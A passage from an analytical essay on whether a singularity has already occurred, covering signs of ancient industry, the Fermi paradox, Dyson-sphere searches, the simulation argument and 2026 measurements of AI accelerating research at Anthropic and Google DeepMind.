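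An AI company would find it harder to keep such a lead secret. Training and running a leading model usually takes many people, and they often move to rival firms. Some companies now also give outsiders internal access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. A secret lead of several months is therefore easy to believe, but one of several years would require unusual discipline from everyone involved. How much a company could hide in several months depends on how fast its models are improving.

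## The view that superintelligence arose before us or elsewhere

A superintelligence could also have gone unnoticed because it arose among other beings, long before humans existed or very far away. Writers have suggested three settings: the Earth's distant past, other stars and galaxies, and a world outside the universe that people can observe.

### An earlier industry on Earth

In *The Silurian Hypothesis* (2018), NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether geologists could tell if another industrial civilisation had lived on Earth millions of years ago. They took the name from intelligent reptiles in the television series *Doctor Who*. They wrote that they "strongly doubt" any such civilisation existed, but they wanted to work out what the evidence for one would look like.

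"The Silurian Hypothesis" concerns industry rather than superintelligence, and defines industry as the use of external energy sources on a global scale. Finding an ancient industry would not show that a singularity had followed it. But a superintelligence that arose on Earth would presumably have needed some industry first, so looking for the traces the paper discusses is a reasonable way to start searching for one.

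Buildings, machines and bones, the obvious things to look for, rarely last. The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old. Complex life has lived on land for about 400 million years, but the sediment on the ocean floor goes back only about 170 million because the floor sinks back into the Earth's interior. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface today, and geologists have seen only a minute fraction of the ancient surface. Palaeontologists have found only a few thousand nearly complete dinosaurs, a handful for every 100,000 years, so a species as short-lived as *Homo sapiens* has been so far might have left no known fossils. Schmidt and Frank conclude that people are unlikely to find objects or bones from a civilisation more than about four million years old.

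Chemical traces spread much further than buildings. Deep-sea mud accumulates at a few centimetres every thousand years at most, so three centuries of industry would leave a layer about a centimetre thick. The carbon in that layer would contain a lower proportion of carbon-13 than usual, because coal and oil come from living things, which take up less carbon-13 than seawater and rocks contain. Burning these fuels has already lowered the proportion in the air and the surface ocean by about one part in a thousand. Warming changes the oxygen isotopes in shells, fertiliser changes the nitrogen in sediment, and mining and manufacturing add metals such as lead and chromium. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of alien technology, also suggests looking for odd geological structures left by very large mines.

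Natural events have produced most of these chemical signs before. During the Paleocene-Eocene Thermal Maximum, about 56 million years ago, a large amount of carbon entered the air and sea, perhaps in less than 5,000 years. Temperatures rose by 5 to 7°C, carbon-13 fell by more than three parts in a thousand, and several metals became more abundant in sediment. Almost all the changes geologists have found go in the same direction as today's and are of similar size. The carbon may have come from magma that pushed into sediments rich in organic matter. Volcanoes and power stations leave much the same signature when they release the same kind of carbon.

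Speed might tell them apart, since today's changes seem much faster. But burrowing animals mix the layers of mud, and geological dating methods cannot reliably identify an event that lasted only a few centuries.

Some substances would be far more convincing. Plastics might survive in sediment for a very long time, though nobody knows how long. Synthetic molecules might also be recognizable, because factories usually make complex molecules in both left-handed and right-handed forms, while living things make almost entirely one or the other. A nuclear war could leave plutonium-244, which has a half-life of 80.8 million years and no known natural source except exploding stars. About 62% of any plutonium-244 from 56 million years ago would remain. But another species might never have made plastics or nuclear weapons. It would be more likely to have burned fossil fuels, and natural events can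 leave similar traces.

Schmidt and Frank also point out that a civilisation has to become less wasteful to last, so a long-lived one might leave no more trace than a short-lived one. A superintelligence that was very careful with its planet could therefore have left little evidence. But it would have had to leave room for all later life to evolve, and then either disappear or stay out of sight, which makes it less plausible than a brief industrial civilisation that destroyed itself. Any equipment that an earlier civilisation left on the Moon should also have lasted much longer than its cities, because the Moon has no rain, rivers or moving plates.

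### Where everybody is

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi is said to have asked colleagues over lunch where everybody was. The Milky Way is roughly 100,000 light-years across and more than ten billion years old. A civilisation spreading at 1% of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why nobody has seen such a civilisation if they are common.

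Vinge thought the singularity might explain the Fermi paradox. In *Singular Visionary* (Kelly, 1995), an interview for *Wired*, he described two theories: that civilisations destroy themselves, and that they become too weird for anyone to interact with. He had come to favour the second because "I can see us becoming weird". In 2003 he told the writer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the paradox was a kind of counterpart to the singularity, with the mystery in space instead of in the near future.

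Bostrom disagreed, because he expected any superintelligence to colonise space quickly. If he was right, we should have easily noticed a singularity nearby in the last few million years.

Vinge's explanation accounts better for the lack of communication from superintelligences elsewhere than for the lack of visible evidence of them. People might not understand what a superintelligence was doing with a star's energy, but they could still notice that the star had dimmed. The explanation also has to hold for every civilisation, because a single one that expanded as Bostrom described would be a counterexample.

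In *The transcension hypothesis* (2012), the futurist John Smart argued that advanced civilisations would not expand because they always turn inwards. They pack ever more computing into less space, using less energy and time for each step, until they live in something like a black hole. He thought black holes might be ideal places for computing and for meeting other civilisations, since time passes so slowly near one that a civilisation could wait there while others caught up.

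Smart's hypothesis predicts that stray radio signals will stop as each civilisation goes through its own singularity. It also predicts that planets with signs of life will be rarer towards the inner part of the galaxy's habitable zone, where civilisations have had longer to leave. Nobody can check either prediction yet, because astronomers have found no inhabited planet besides the Earth. The hypothesis is weakest in its claim that advanced civilisations always turn to smaller and denser technology. People have made computer chips much smaller and denser, but they have also built more of them, in ever larger data centres that use more electricity. Miniaturisation alone therefore does not explain why a civilisation would give up the rest of the galaxy.

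Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, needs no change of direction, only speed. Michael Garrett, a radio astronomer, supposes that other people can detect a civilisation only while its technology lies between two levels, K_min and K_max. Below the lower level its signals are too weak, and above the upper level it uses methods that nobody here knows how to look for. If technology grows exponentially at a rate α, the time between the two levels is

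τ = (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min)

Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold, or about twenty doublings, before it becomes obsolete, so a civilisation is detectable for about twenty times as long as its technology takes to double. He estimates the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy at any one time by multiplying τ by 0.01 a year, a figure based on optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise.

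| Doubling time | Detectable for about | Detectable civilisations at one time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 100 years | 1 |
| 1 year | 20 years | 0.2 |

The last row describes a civilisation run by self-improving machines. If these figures are right, the galaxy could have produced very many superintelligences and people would probably still see none.

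The result barely depends on the millionfold figure, because of the logarithm, but it depends heavily on there being an upper level past which a civilisation becomes invisible. Garrett's best evidence for such a level is that people have replaced a few very powerful broadcasting antennas with billions of weak, directional devices within fifty years. That shows how radio signals might fade, but not how a civilisation could hide its energy use. He also accepts that an automatic beacon might keep transmitting long after its makers had moved on, and he recommends looking for waste heat.

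Robin Hanson and three colleagues took Bostrom's side on expansion in 2021, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They began with a different puzzle, why humans seem to have appeared so early. If evolution has to get through several very unlikely steps, most advanced life should appear late, on planets whose small stars burn for trillions of years, yet the universe is less than 14 billion years old. They proposed that "grabby" civilisations expand, change whatever they reach and stop new civilisations from arising there, so any other civilisation must appear before the grabby ones arrive. Fitting this model to the Earth's history, they estimated that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume and could meet humanity in 200 million to two billion years.

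People would not have seen a fast-expanding civilisation because its light would reach them only shortly before its ships. Suppose a civilisation begins expanding a billion light-years away. At half the speed of light, its ships arrive a billion years after the first light from its expansion. At 90%, the gap is about 110 million years, and at 99% it is about ten million. For most of history, an observer in the ships' path would see no sign of the expansion.

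This ingeniously combines Bostrom's idea of expansion with Fermi's question about why we see no aliens. But the estimate of the speed of expansion relies partly on the fact that nobody has seen any aliens, so that fact cannot also count as a successful prediction. The puzzle of why humans appeared so early would largely disappear if planets around small, long-lived stars turned out to be poor places for advanced life.

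### Searches for waste heat

Any civilisation that uses energy must get rid of it as heat, however strange its purposes. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in 1960 that a civilisation that surrounded its star with energy collectors would therefore glow in the infrared. Astronomers now call any large swarm of such collectors a Dyson sphere, even if it catches only part of the light. A swarm at about room temperature glows most strongly at a wavelength of about ten micrometres, where ordinary stars are faint, so astronomers can look for stars that are brighter in the infrared than expected.

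*Project Hephaistos* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) searched for partial Dyson spheres around about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. About 320,000 showed up at both of the most important infrared wavelengths. The team compared these with 220,745 models of stars with partial Dyson spheres, and about 11,000 of the stars fitted well. After removing stars in dusty nebulae, faint detections and blurred images, they had seven candidates, all M dwarfs (small, cool stars).

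The models covered only swarms that catch at least 10% of a star's light. Around a star like the Sun, that is about two trillion times the power humanity uses, so the search could easily have missed a civilisation far more advanced than ours.

In the project's third paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied the seven stars and three similar ones. They looked like ordinary mature M dwarfs, which made the usual natural explanation, a disc of dust around a young star, less likely. Background galaxies have proved a much better explanation. The images from WISE, the infrared telescope that supplied the data, are so blurred that a star and a dusty galaxy far behind it can look like a single object. Radio images by Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025), in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G*, revealed such a galaxy behind one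 candidate. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked the other nine in older images. In the project's fourth paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) reported observations of two candidates with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope.

| Candidate | What astronomers found |
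|---|---|
| A | A radio source nearby, which suggests a background galaxy |
| B | Strong evidence of a background radio source |
| C | Strong evidence of another object 3.5 arcseconds away |
| D and E | Background galaxies about one arcsecond away, seen by Webb |
| F and I | No obvious sign of a background object so far |
| G | A galaxy with an active black hole, more than five arcseconds away |
| H and J | Marginal evidence of a background object |

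The Webb images settle the question for D and E because they show a separate galaxy beside each star, and that galaxy supplied most of the infrared light. A Dyson sphere warm enough to fit the data would be so close to its star that even Webb would see the two as one point of light.

Objects F and I are still unexplained, but that is weak evidence for anything artificial, because Ren and colleagues also found no obvious sign of a galaxy behind D before observations with the Webb telescope revealed one.

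The original team thought background galaxies could account for only a few candidates, and Zackrisson and colleagues explain what went wrong with that estimate. The team estimated that about 12 stars in every million would appear very close to a suitable galaxy. They applied this rate to the roughly 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But some of those stars were detected only because a galaxy behind them made them look bright enough. Applied to all five million stars, the same rate gives about 60 cases. That figure is too high, since other checks would have caught most of these galaxies, but it shows how easily a search for rare objects can pick up chance alignments.

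A superintelligence that had spread through its galaxy would be visible from much further away. Wright and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II*, concluded from WISE data that civilisations using about as much power as a galaxy's total starlight are very rare, unless WISE could not detect their heat. In the next paper of the series, Griffith and colleagues (2015) examined about 100,000 objects and found no galaxy that turned more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. In 2016, Brian Lacki looked for galaxies that were completely enclosed and radiating at just above the temperature of empty space, and found none among about three million.

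Two searches from 2026 set stricter limits. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used 19,617 nearby galaxies to conclude that at most about one in 6,200 converts starlight equal to at least 21% of the Milky Way's output into heat at around room temperature. If a fraction f of galaxies had detectable waste heat, the chance of finding none in a sample of N would be about e^(−fN). This chance is 5% when fN is 3, so finding none implies with 95% confidence that f is below 3/N.

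Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in the fifth paper of the Ĝ series, object that this method removes galaxies whose infrared colours suggest an active black hole or a burst of star formation. A galaxy full of Dyson spheres would have similar colours, so the method could remove the galaxies the search is meant to find. Huang and colleagues also noticed this but reported that their limits hardly changed when they kept those galaxies in. However, their method only sets an upper limit on waste heat from Dyson spheres and could not identify that heat if it were present.

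Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, dust and black hole of each galaxy at 24 wavelengths. They tested the method by adding artificial waste heat to the data and checking that they could find it. In quiet galaxies with few young stars, they could detect swarms that used only 4–5% of the starlight. They found none in 129 galaxies. Because the sample is small, up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have swarms that catch a quarter of their light.

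Together, these searches make it unlikely that superintelligences commonly take over whole galaxies and run them on starlight. This counts against Bostrom's wave of colonisation if singularities are common, but not if they are very rare. A typical galaxy in the larger 2026 sample is about 270 million light-years away, so the searches cannot detect anything that has happened there in the last 270 million years or so. They provide little evidence against Vinge's or Smart's view, because they could not detect a civilisation that uses little energy.

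### A world outside this one

In *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003), Bostrom considered a "posthuman" civilisation, one with nearly all the technology that physics allows. It could run simulations of its ancestors so detailed that the simulated people were conscious. He argued that at least one of three statements is true:

- Almost all civilisations at humanity's level die out before becoming posthuman.
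- Almost no posthuman civilisations run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
- People like us are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The argument is mostly arithmetic. Let p be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, q the fraction of those that run such simulations, and n the average number that each of these runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the fraction of all people who are simulated is

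pqn/(pqn + 1)

Suppose that only 1% of civilisations become posthuman (p), only 1% of those are interested in simulating their ancestors (q), and each interested one runs a million simulations (n). Then pqn is 100, and 99% of all people are simulated. Bostrom thought n could be enormous, because he estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate all the thoughts in human history using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second. So unless p or q is extremely small, nearly everyone is simulated, and people with no evidence either way should conclude that they probably are too.

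Bostrom thought it sensible to divide one's confidence roughly equally among the three statements, and did not claim that people are in a simulation. Anyone who is sure that a singularity is coming has more reason to suspect that they are in one, because they have largely ruled out the possibility that civilisations die out first.

The argument assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and people who reject this can reject the conclusion. It points to a past superintelligence only if we also assume that a civilisation able to simulate billions of minds would have built or become something much more intelligent than a person. This seems likely, though copying human minds is not the same as improving on them. If both assumptions are right and people are simulated, a singularity has already happened in the simulators' world, and all of human history came after it.

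A simulation need not leave any traces. Bostrom suggested that its makers could fill in microscopic details only when somebody looked, and edit the memories of anyone who noticed a mistake. A carelessly built simulation might be easier to detect. In 2012 the physicists Silas Beane, Zohreh Davoudi and Martin Savage asked what would happen if the simulators represented space as a grid of points, as physicists do when they simulate the particles inside atoms. The grid would limit a particle's energy. It would also make the most energetic cosmic rays, which are particles from space, travel differently along the grid's axes than diagonally across it.

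The energies of known cosmic rays imply that any such grid has a spacing of less than about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres, around a trillionth of the width of a proton. Nobody has found the pattern of directions that the physicists described, but this is only weak evidence against a simulation because the simulators could use a finer grid, or none.

In 2025 two groups of physicists argued that a simulation is impossible. The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argued from energy requirements in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*. Physics limits how much information an object of a given size and mass can contain, and the limit for the Earth is about 10⁷⁵ bits. Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing every bit once at the temperature of empty space would take about as much energy as converting the entire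 mass of 140,000 Suns. Vazza also considered a much coarser Earth, with only enough detail to match experiments on high-energy neutrinos, and judged that simulating it would be infeasible too.

This is a strong argument against simulating the whole Earth in full detail from inside a universe like ours. But Bostrom's simulators only have to give people consistent experiences. They could make up a neutrino detector's reading without calculating the neutrino's path through the Earth. They might also live under different physical laws, with far more energy available. Vazza accepts that his limits apply only if their universe works like ours.

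*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, by Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two colleagues, uses logic to argue that no computer could simulate reality. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The paper argues that a complete theory of physics would have the same gap, so reality must include something that no algorithm can produce.

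This doesn't seem to follow. In the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by a few simple rules, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out. Yet any laptop can run the game one step at a time. A simulator likewise only has to calculate what happens next, without proving every truth about the future. Faizal and his colleagues would need to show that some physical event is impossible to compute, and nobody has found one. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has argued nearly the reverse: if the laws of physics are computable, a universe could contain a computer that simulates that entire universe, including the computer itself.

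## Whether AI progress has begun to feed on itself

Good's intelligence explosion requires AI that speeds up its own improvement. Altman's July 2026 announcement that the singularity had arrived would mean little without such self-improvement, and Klainerman denied that the process could yet sustain itself. By late 2026, outsiders had begun to measure how much AI was speeding up research inside the companies that build it. The results from the two companies with the most public evidence conflict.

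### What a runaway would look like in data

In a runaway, the growth rate would keep rising because AI was doing more and better research. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown fast since 2005, doubling about every sixteen months, but its growth rate has not risen. A single jump in the pace of progress would not be a runaway either. If a new AI assistant made every researcher twice as productive, progress might be faster from then on without speeding up again.

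*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a condition for AI progress to keep accelerating. If AI systems do all the research into AI software on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets them do twice as much research. Progress then accelerates if each doubling of research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency.

Let r be the number of times the software doubles when the total effort spent on it doubles. Each doubling of the software then needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the AI workforce is effectively twice as large. So each doubling takes

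2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, the next doubling needs 1.78 times the effort from twice the workforce, and takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times the effort and takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took a year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
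|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 | about 18,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 | 2.5 years |

Davidson and another colleague estimated r at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers almost every outcome anyone has proposed, from an explosion to a near halt. At 1.2, progress would accelerate fairly gently, and how dramatic this felt would depend mostly on how fast progress was when AI took over the research. If the first doubling took a month instead of a year, ten doublings would take about six months.

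Software is only one of three feedback loops that Davidson and colleagues describe.

| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would accelerate | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Finds better algorithms, data and training methods | About three months to train a leading model | 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and the machines that make them | Many months to adapt factories and print a new stock of chips | 65% | About a millionfold |
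| Chip production | Runs robots that build and operate chip factories | Years to build a factory | 80% | About a hundred-thousandfold, using energy captured on Earth |

The estimates are very rough, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The slowest loop, in which robots build more robots and factories, is the most likely to accelerate because doubling the number of robots doubles their output, and better designs increase it further. Software progress is less certain to accelerate because the easy discoveries may run out.

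A runaway could therefore begin in software, stall, and resume years later through chips and factories. It could also start slowly in industry, without the software stage. The delays make Vinge's hard takeoff, which would take only a few hundred hours, look unlikely. They do not rule it out, because developers can improve a model after its main training in much less than three months.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

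*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the most detailed measurement so far. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

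The main evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are.

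METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration, but it thought other factors had probably helped in late 2025. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The 80% is harder for readers to check than the arithmetic behind the 1.9, but it matters more to whether AI progress could run away.

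The measurement also shows only one bend in a line, and a permanent one-off gain in researchers' productivity would produce the same bend as the first year of runaway progress. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told it of "signs of life". According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

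Test scores, like intelligence in Walsh's objection to Kurzweil, have no natural unit, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how the index spaces easy and hard tests. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, but these were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of problems. Epoch found no acceleration on a fourth measure, which excluded outside tools and had not been a focus of recent training, though it had too little early data to be sure.

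Part of the bend may have come from people finding a training method that works especially well on checkable tasks, which made scores on those tasks rise faster. That would be a real advance, but it would not require AI to have done any of the research.

Tests can also hide acceleration as models get nearly everything right, because a score cannot rise above 100%. The title of a later METR study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), which begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. That would make runaway progress harder to detect if it began.

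### From faster researchers to faster progress

Another approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them, or to time them with and without it. The results vary widely. In one of its forecasts, the AI Futures Project cites a METR experiment in which AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join an experiment where they might have to work without it. In the same forecast, the project also cites an estimated speedup of 1.7 times for all AI research work, and an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff in which the average was four times.

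In a May review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) judged that such surveys provide little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the wording could influence the answers, and earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge their own speed-up. By November, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about twelve times.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a figure this high is plausible. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic report. Her argument has three steps:

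- Better software and more training compute both contribute to progress. If they used to contribute equally and only software speeds up, it must go three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's own range is two to three.
- Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
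- Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace for several months takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

The staff's estimate and Cotra's calculation support each other a little, but less than they seem to, because the calculation depends on the assumption that AI caused the doubling, and the staff may have been too optimistic for the same reasons as before.

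Cotra regards the tenfold figure as a sign of how powerful the AI already is. It is also a sign of how much of that power fails to speed up progress. With equal shares throughout, doubling the pace takes nine times the labour, and doubling it again takes 49 times the original labour, before allowing for ideas running out. AI can supply labour in huge quantities, so this does not prevent a runaway, but speeding up researchers tenfold is very different from speeding up AI progress tenfold.

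Karthik Tadepalli disputes how much of the speed-up belongs to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Tripling software progress takes about seven times the labour if research compute, the chips that run experiments, stays on its earlier trend, but only three times the labour if compute triples too. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become faster would have a strong reason to buy them more chips, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

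METR ruled out training compute but not research compute, so both could be right. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as the cause. If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was still the reason for the purchase. But a feedback loop that depends on budgets and chip factories is slower and easier to interrupt than one that runs inside a computer.

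Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and she thinks it already has met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

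### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, instead found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. According to the news site Decrypt, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of changes. An internal capability index had risen steadily. The new model, Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

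AI can write most of the code without making research any faster, because the steps that AI has not sped up still limit the pace. The extra code can also go into testing more ideas of lower quality.

A month later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI was helping to design models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find errors. Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in five weeks. Kavukcuoglu said people would keep overseeing the process, and did not claim that it ran by itself.

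The two accounts can both be true of the same month, and they do not establish that a runaway began at Google between October and November. AI may have become important to research that would otherwise have slowed down as ideas got harder to find, in which case it would be keeping progress steady rather than accelerating it. Four releases in five weeks is weak evidence of acceleration, since the versions differed in how they traded speed against depth. A measured index should count for more here than an interview, though both come from Google.

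DeepMind's strategy chief has also presented the industry's spending as a bet on recursive self-improvement, which he compared to steam engines building the next steam engine, according to The Next Web. Steam power did help to make better steam engines for more than a century, but the British economy grew at around 2% a year, which suggests that a technology can help to improve itself without causing explosive growth.

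### Two forecasts

The AI Futures Project's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), uses METR's two numbers to estimate AI's contribution to the speed-up. If Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

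The forecasters then estimated when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, using several methods.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |
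| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The last date moves later if the speed-up was only 1.2-fold in May, because the model's fastest runs no longer fit. The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent. The report on Anthropic was the forecasters' biggest single source, and most of the simple methods assume that a trend of a year or two will continue. Three of the four methods reach 2027 or 2028 without any further acceleration from automation, so they do not require a runaway.

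In November, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 essay, he and Matthew Barnett had argued that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and less from automating research, partly because research depends on experiments and equipment as well as thinking.

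Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about how much a shortage of experiments limits what extra researchers can achieve. In the formula Tadepalli uses, more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. If research instead needs labour and experiments in roughly fixed proportions, extra labour soon stops helping altogether. METR's finding counts against the strictest version of this view, because Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. The finding is weaker evidence if research compute grew as much as Tadepalli supposes.

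### Nordhaus's tests for the economy

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), the economist William Nordhaus used national statistics to test whether improvements in computing were about to make the whole economy grow ever faster, and concluded that they were not.

His argument depends on how spending changes when something becomes very cheap. Suppose computing output grows by 30% a year and everything else by 1%. If computing is a tenth of the economy, total growth is 3.9%. If falling prices lead people to spend so much more on computing that it becomes half the economy, total growth is 15.5%, and it keeps rising as computing's share does. But if people buy more computing and still spend less of their income on it, its share shrinks and total growth falls toward 1%. This happened with farming in rich countries, where food became cheap and farms became a tiny part of the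 economy.

The same reasoning applies to production. If computers and other capital can easily replace workers, businesses will use more and more capital, and the number of people will no longer limit output. Nordhaus derived several signs of a coming singularity and looked for them mainly in American data.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | United States since then |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share of income on goods whose prices fall fast | No | Housing and health care still take far more of household budgets than electronics and software |
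| Productivity grows faster and faster | No, growth had slowed | Output per hour grew by 2–3% a year in 2024 and 2025, against about 1.5% from 2005 to 2019 |
| Capital takes a growing share of income | Yes, slowly | Workers' share of business output fell to 53.8% in late 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947 |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No | No clear change |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Yes, slowly | Still rising, as companies build data centres |
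| Wages grow faster and faster | No | Hourly pay rose about 1% a year faster than prices in 2024 and 2025 |

Nordhaus calculated that, at recent rates, even the two signs he found would take roughly a century to reach the levels a singularity requires.

The table includes wages because they rise during a singularity in Nordhaus's model. Workers receive a shrinking share of output, but output grows so fast that their pay still increases. People usually expect a singularity to make workers poorer, and someone who thinks AI will replace workers completely would drop this test.

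The newer productivity figures show faster growth than those Nordhaus had, but output per hour also grew by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, and that boom ended without leading to a singularity. The fall in workers' share of output is harder to dismiss, but it began around 2000, long before language models, and economists have also blamed the growing power of large companies and competition from abroad.

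Information technology has changed the most since 2021. The Next Web reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter of 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. These figures measure what companies spent on building AI and would be the same even if the data centres turned out to be useless, so they don't show that a singularity has happened.

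Nordhaus's tests work well for detecting a runaway across the whole economy, but poorly for detecting one inside an AI company. A few thousand researchers could become ten times faster without moving any national statistic for a year or more. The chip production loop would be easier to detect because robots building factories would soon raise the ratio of capital to output, which hasn't happened yet.

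### Telling a runaway from rising investment

Total AI revenue can look like runaway growth even when no single company's growth is accelerating. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

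In a made-up example, one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and multiplies it by ten every year. Their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third, although neither company's own growth rate changes. The combined growth rate can never exceed tenfold a year, whereas a true runaway would have no such limit.

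Todd describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for more computing, which makes better AI and brings in more revenue. This is also a feedback loop involving AI, but it can run without AI doing any research. It would slow down if investors lost confidence or chip factories could not keep up.

The clearest evidence for a runaway would be progress that kept accelerating after spending on chips and staff had levelled off, as might happen in a chip shortage or a financial crash. If AI was speeding up its own software research, capability per unit of computing should keep rising ever faster, but if investment was driving progress, it should slow within a year or so.

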